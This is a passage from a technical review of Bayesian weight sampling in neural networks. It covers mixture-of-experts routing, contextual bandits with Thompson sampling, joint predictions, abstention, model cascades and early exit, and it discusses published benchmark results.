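Li says the study is limited because all the weight-space methods tested treat the weights as independent. This isn't quite right for dropout and SWAG, which both produce correlated noise, but none of the tested routers has a covariance designed to grow in unfamiliar directions. The poor results on Qwen are evidence against dropout and SWAG at the settings tested, but they don't show how a better approximation to the weight posterior would perform.

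The closest relevant experiment puts such a covariance on the experts and leaves the router fixed. Dialameh and colleagues build a separate Gaussian for each expert from the tokens that the expert processed:

Hₑ = Fₑ + λI

The posterior covariance is the inverse of Hₑ. Fₑ adds up a contribution from every token sent to expert e, and λ is the precision of the prior. An expert that processed few tokens has a small Fₑ and therefore a wide distribution over its weights. A typical expert matrix has millions of entries, so the method never forms Fₑ in full and instead approximates it from two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients. At rank 10, the main calculation for each expert involves only a 100 × 100 matrix.

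The experiments used Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE with six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. On Qwen, the method had a lower ECE than a Laplace approximation on adapters in five of the six tasks. On DeepSeek, it had the best ECE and NLL on every task, including in comparison with dropout and ensembles. When Qwen was trained only on OpenBookQA, the method also had the highest accuracy on five other question sets.

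Part of that advantage may come from training the experts directly, because the competing methods mostly used adapters. A small amount of Gaussian noise around the trained weights should rarely change the preferred answer, so it is unlikely to have raised accuracy. The calibration results are more relevant because they show that an MoE model can become better calibrated without any uncertainty about its routing, and that weight-space methods can work well on the same two models where dropout and SWAG routers performed poorly. Li and Wicker regard the approach as complementary to theirs but more resource-intensive. Neither group compares the two approaches directly, and their fine-tuning differs too much for a fair comparison of the published numbers.

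### A dropout router for damaged photographs

An earlier experiment used dropout to change the routing decision itself. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deweather Mixture-of-Experts with Uncertainty-aware Feature-wise Linear Modulation*, built an image model that removes rain, raindrops and snow from photographs. Its router runs several times with different dropout masks, which gives a mean μ and a variance for each expert's weight. The model then replaces the router's output r with

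Σ⁻¹(r − μ) / ‖Σ⁻¹(r − μ)‖

where Σ is a diagonal matrix of the variances. Dividing by the variance gives more influence to experts whose weights change little between masks. An additional loss penalises variance in the selected experts, so training actively pushes the uncertainty down. This makes the router's variance a training tool more than an honest estimate of ignorance.

If μ in the formula is the mean for the same token, subtracting it removes the router's average preference and leaves mainly dropout noise. A router that relied only on noise would be unlikely to help, so the program may calculate the mean differently.

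The table gives the average quality of the restored images in decibels (PSNR, where higher is better). The second design replaces the separate experts with small adjustments to one shared expert, which reduces the model from 44.2 to 18.5 million parameters.

| Experts | Ordinary router | Dropout router |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 28.40 | 28.43 |
| Shared, with adjustments | 28.32 | 28.45 |

With separate experts, the gain of 0.03 decibels is equivalent to a reduction of about 0.7 per cent in squared error. Results improved for rain and snow but were slightly worse for raindrops. The shared design gained 0.13 decibels, or about 3 per cent. The router added only 0.3 per cent to the computation, so even a small benefit might be worthwhile. However, Zhang and colleagues do not separate the effect of the dropout samples from that of the extra loss. The natural comparison would be a plain router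 with the same normalisation and no dropout.

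## Choosing actions, exits and models with sampled weights

A router learns only from the experts it selects. An agent in a bandit problem faces the same difficulty. In each round, the agent sees some information, called the context, picks one action and receives a reward, but it never observes what reward the other actions would have given. Its regret is the reward it missed by not always taking the action with the highest expected reward.

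An agent that always takes the action with the best current estimate can get stuck, because one unlucky early result may put it off a good action for ever. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses weight samples to avoid this:

1. Draw one weight sample from the posterior.
2. Use it to predict the reward of every action in the current context.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction.
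4. Add the result to the data and update the posterior.

The agent then takes each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. Suppose action A has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and B has 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the agent tries B 35 per cent of the time. Once data have narrowed B's standard deviation to 0.1, it tries B only 8 per cent of the time. Li's routers average their weight samples before selecting. Doing that here would remove the exploration, because A always has the higher average.

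*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested how well this works with approximate posteriors. It compared dropout, bootstrapped networks, variational methods, Gaussian processes, several kinds of noisy SGD and Bayesian linear regression. Bootstrapped networks are ensembles whose members may each train on a different random part of the data.

### Results on the bandit benchmark

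Most of the tasks came from real data. In one, the agent decides whether to eat a mushroom. Eating a safe one gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal probability, and leaving the mushroom gives 0.

Riquelme and colleagues also designed an artificial task, the wheel, that requires exploration. The context is a random point in a disc. One of five actions gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. The other four give about 1.0, except in the rim, where one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50. In the version below, the rim covers 9.75 per cent of the disc.

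The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random choices, before any tuning on other bandit tasks.

| Method | Mushrooms | Space shuttle | Forest cover | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network, no sampling | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 104.7 |
| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 108.2 |
| Ten bootstrapped networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 102.6 |
| SGD at a constant learning rate | 26.4 | 6.8 | 22.5 | 111.4 |
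| Bayesian regression on learned features | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |

On the real tasks, the greedy network often did nearly as well, and Riquelme and colleagues conclude that the randomness of SGD frequently provides enough exploration. Dropout's small gains on two of these tasks might also come from better training, since no control used dropout only in training.

The methods' scores differ much more on the wheel. From the average rewards, an agent that always chose the safe action would score about 120, so dropout and the bootstrapped networks were nearly stuck on it. The agents began by trying every action three times, which gives only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one reward of 50. Without one, all ten networks can learn that the four risky actions give a reward of 1.0, and so make similar predictions, which is the explanation Riquelme and colleagues suggest. Tuning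 on another task lowered both methods' scores to about 63, still far above the regression's 11.4.

The successful method trains an ordinary network, then fits a separate Bayesian linear regression for each action, using the network's last hidden layer as features. The posterior covariance has the same data-dependent form as in the earlier regression example, so an action's predicted reward stays uncertain in directions of feature space where the agent has not tried it. The posterior is also exact for the given features, whereas the variational methods learned their uncertainty by gradient training between decisions. In a linear test, stopping that training early hurt performance more than the variational approximation did.

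### How a poor posterior affects its own data

In a bandit, a bad approximation also determines which data the agent collects next. An agent stuck on one action gathers almost no evidence about the others. Its approximate posterior can then closely match the exact posterior for the data it has collected, even though the agent's regret is very high.

Approximating each weight's distribution more closely can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, and the context is (1, 1), so the predicted reward is their sum. The exact standard deviation of that sum is 0.45. Keeping the two variances but dropping the correlation gives 1.41, while mean-field variational inference, which chooses different variances, gives 0.62.

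Riquelme and colleagues ran both approximations on linear bandits with 20 actions. The first explored too much, and its regret became much worse as the number of dimensions grew. The second did better than the exact posterior. As with the image classifiers compared with HMC, a closer match to the exact posterior did not guarantee better results.

### Later bandit benchmarks

The wheel is still in use, for example in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026), but the best scores have improved. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue that regression on the last layer is overconfident because it leaves out uncertainty from the earlier layers. Their method measures how the output responds to each earlier weight, approximates those responses with the last-layer features, and adds the result to the last layer's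 uncertainty. On the same version of the wheel, this cut regret from 12.1 to 4.7 per cent of the regret from random choice. When the rim covered only 2 per cent of the disc, regret fell from 55.8 to 21.8 per cent.

This improvement need not contradict the finding by Wilson and colleagues that the last layer is about as good as the whole network. The new formula is the same as ordinary last-layer regression with a wider prior, whose covariance is I + AᵀA instead of I, where A is the matrix that predicts the earlier layers' responses. A variational method restricted to the last layer also scored 4.8. So the improvement shows that the usual last-layer spread was too small for this task, but not that an agent has to sample the earlier weights.

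Simple methods remain competitive with more careful sampling. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) drew weight samples by Langevin Monte Carlo, a close relative of SGLD, and compared this approach with a network that takes a random action with a small, declining probability. Among the five methods in their main comparison, this simple rule had the lowest total regret on three of six real tasks, and standard Thompson sampling had the lowest on two. On forest cover, total regret was 4,629 for the simple rule and 7,594 for standard Thompson sampling. Results varied a good deal across the five runs, but Anand and Liaw conclude that SGD already provides much of the exploration.

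Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout perform poorly on the wheel bandit, but they are convenient. According to *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023), they are the most common ways to draw weight samples for bandits in practice.

### Why two inputs need the same weight sample

Some decisions depend on several predictions at once. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films and wants the user to like at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types, and each type corresponds to one setting of the model's weights. The table shows the probability that the user likes each film.

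| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight sample | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second weight sample | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the best averages, and recommending them together succeeds 87 per cent of the time. Recommending films 1 and 2 together almost always succeeds, because each type of user likes one of them. Neither the averages nor the individual variances show this, and the variances make films 1 and 2 look riskier.

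The right choice depends on the joint prediction, the probability of each combination of outcomes. Sampling weights provides this automatically if each sample scores both films. Drawing a fresh sample for each film removes the dependence between their outcomes. The estimated success rate of films 1 and 2 then falls to 75 per cent, below the 85 per cent estimated for films 3 and 4, so the service chooses the worse pair. Routers that draw separate logit noise for each token lose the same kind of information.

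Joint predictions also matter when an agent can learn from its choices. Wen and colleagues describe a bandit in which all actions but one are known to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The remaining action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal chances. Every action has an average reward of 0.5, so an agent that uses only single-round predictions can't tell which is worth testing. With 100 actions, picking at random takes 100 rounds on average to find the informative one. Thompson sampling takes two on average, because half of its weight samples predict that this action always gives 1.

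They also prove an upper bound on the regret of a form of Thompson sampling after T rounds with K actions and rewards of 0 or 1:

regret ≤ √(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

Here τ is the number of future outcomes per action that the agent predicts jointly, and ε is the largest expected KL divergence of those predictions from the exact ones. The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second bounds the added regret from an imperfect posterior, and it keeps growing with T unless the joint predictions are accurate and cover many outcomes. The bound is loose. Regret can never exceed 1 per round, so with ten actions the bound is uninformative unless τ exceeds 50.

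### Joint predictions from real networks

Using the same sampled weights for every input does not guarantee good joint predictions, because the samples' predictions must also differ on the right inputs. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) used small neural networks to generate random two-class problems, so the true probabilities were known. It trained each method on 1 to 1,000 examples and measured KL loss on single inputs and on groups of ten.

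| Method | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss should be ten times its single-input loss, apart from sampling error. Dropout and the ordinary ensemble scored almost the same as the single network, so their samples carried very little information about which errors occur together, even though both methods were tuned partly on joint loss.

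Prior functions reduced the joint loss by about a quarter without improving single predictions. Each ensemble member has a fixed random network, its prior function, added to its output, and only the rest of the member is trained. Training can cancel the random part where there are data, but the members still disagree elsewhere. Starting router copies from slightly different weights, as suggested earlier, would work similarly.

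Osband and colleagues then used the same methods, except for the slow Langevin sampler, in a bandit with 1,000 actions. Total regret was strongly correlated with joint loss but not significantly with single-input loss. The data came from networks much like the ones being tested, which may favor some methods. However, the pattern held when the researchers changed the activation function and width of the generating network.

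A method can make coherent joint predictions without sampling all of a network's weights. An epinet is a small network that takes some of a larger network's features and a random vector z as input, and adds a correction to the larger network's output. Holding z fixed across inputs gives one consistent set of predictions, as a weight sample does. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), an agent keeps one z for a whole episode. On a bandit problem, an epinet with two hidden layers of 15 units outperformed large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation.

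This design resembles Li and Wicker's logit-space router, except that the router draws new noise for each token. An epinet is better suited to sharing one random vector z across a text, because its network processes z together with the features and can more easily avoid linking unrelated tokens. It also includes a fixed random prior network, so it doesn't rely on training alone to keep its predictions uncertain where data are scarce.

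### When to abstain

A model that can decline to answer faces a simpler decision than a bandit agent, as long as nobody uses the outcome for further training. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking a person has a loss of 0.25, the model should answer whenever its probability of being right is above 0.75.

Only the predictive average matters here. Whether two weight samples both give an answer a probability of 0.8 or give it 1.0 and 0.6, the expected loss from answering is 0.2. A rule that abstains whenever samples disagree would incur a loss of 0.25 in the second case for no benefit. Disagreement becomes valuable in its own right if the person's answer is added to the training data, because the model then learns from it, as a bandit agent does.

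Weight samples can still help by improving the average. One network might give its answer a probability of 0.95 while two others give the same answer 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the average to 0.65 and sends the question to a person. But better calibration isn't enough to beat a plain confidence threshold. If a network is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, an engineer can use held-out data to set a higher threshold and get the same abstentions. Sampling helps only if it changes the order in which questions go to the person, and ECE does not measure that order. The detection tests on Granite and on adapters don't measure it either, because they tested whether unfamiliar questions could be detected, and a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly.

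### When to use a larger model

Choosing between a cheap and an expensive language model requires estimating how much the expensive one would help. Suppose the cheap model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each of two questions correctly. The expensive model also has a 50 per cent chance on the first, which is ambiguous, but a 90 per cent chance on the second. The expensive model is worth the extra cost only on the second question, but a confidence threshold on the cheap model would route both the same way.

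Epistemic uncertainty could in principle separate the two, because it is meant to exclude ambiguity. Abe and colleagues found a link between ensemble disagreement and the gains from a wider network, which offers some support. But weight samples from a cheap model describe what that model failed to learn and contain no direct information about what the expensive model has learned. Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint may also all share the same mistake.

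The samples also have to save at least as much as they cost to run. If the expensive model costs 20 times as much to run as the cheap one, running five copies of the cheap model instead of one adds the cost of one expensive call for every five questions. To break even with a single cheap model and a confidence threshold, the ensemble must reduce the share of questions sent to the expensive model by 20 percentage points without losing accuracy.

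*DMORE* applies a similar idea inside one language model. It uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate how uncertain the model is about a question, then runs one, two or all of the model's reasoning experts depending on that estimate. Training first specialises the experts, then calibrates the uncertainty estimate, then adjusts the whole system together. On four reasoning benchmarks, *DMORE* matched or beat strong baselines that write out their reasoning, with 28 per cent less computation. That saving could come largely from using less computation on easy questions, which a plain confidence threshold might also achieve. The separate calibration stage makes sense because, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread across dropout samples does not shrink properly as data accumulate.

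### When to stop early

Early exit saves computation by attaching a small output layer, or exit head, partway through a network and stopping there if the head's answer seems good enough. Sampling the layers below the exit would usually take more computation than stopping early saves. If a 32-layer network has an exit after layer 8, running the first eight layers with 35 dropout masks takes 280 layer computations, compared with 32 for one ordinary pass through the whole network.

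Modelling uncertainty only in the exit head's weights takes much less computation. With a Laplace approximation and two classes, the formula from Kristiadi and colleagues gives the average probability without sampling. Suppose one input has a logit of 2 with almost no variance, and another has a logit of 2.5 with a variance of 9. With a plain threshold of 0.85, the network exits early on both, since their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.92. Averaging over the weight uncertainty lowers the second probability to 0.76, so that input continues to the later layers. The averaging reverses the ranking of the two inputs, which adjusting the plain threshold could not do.

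But uncertainty about the head's weights is only one reason to continue. Ten million training examples could determine those weights almost exactly, yet the features at layer 8 could still contain too little information to answer. The spread would then be close to zero while the probability stayed near 0.5. A rule based on the spread would stop too early, while a plain confidence threshold would let the network continue.
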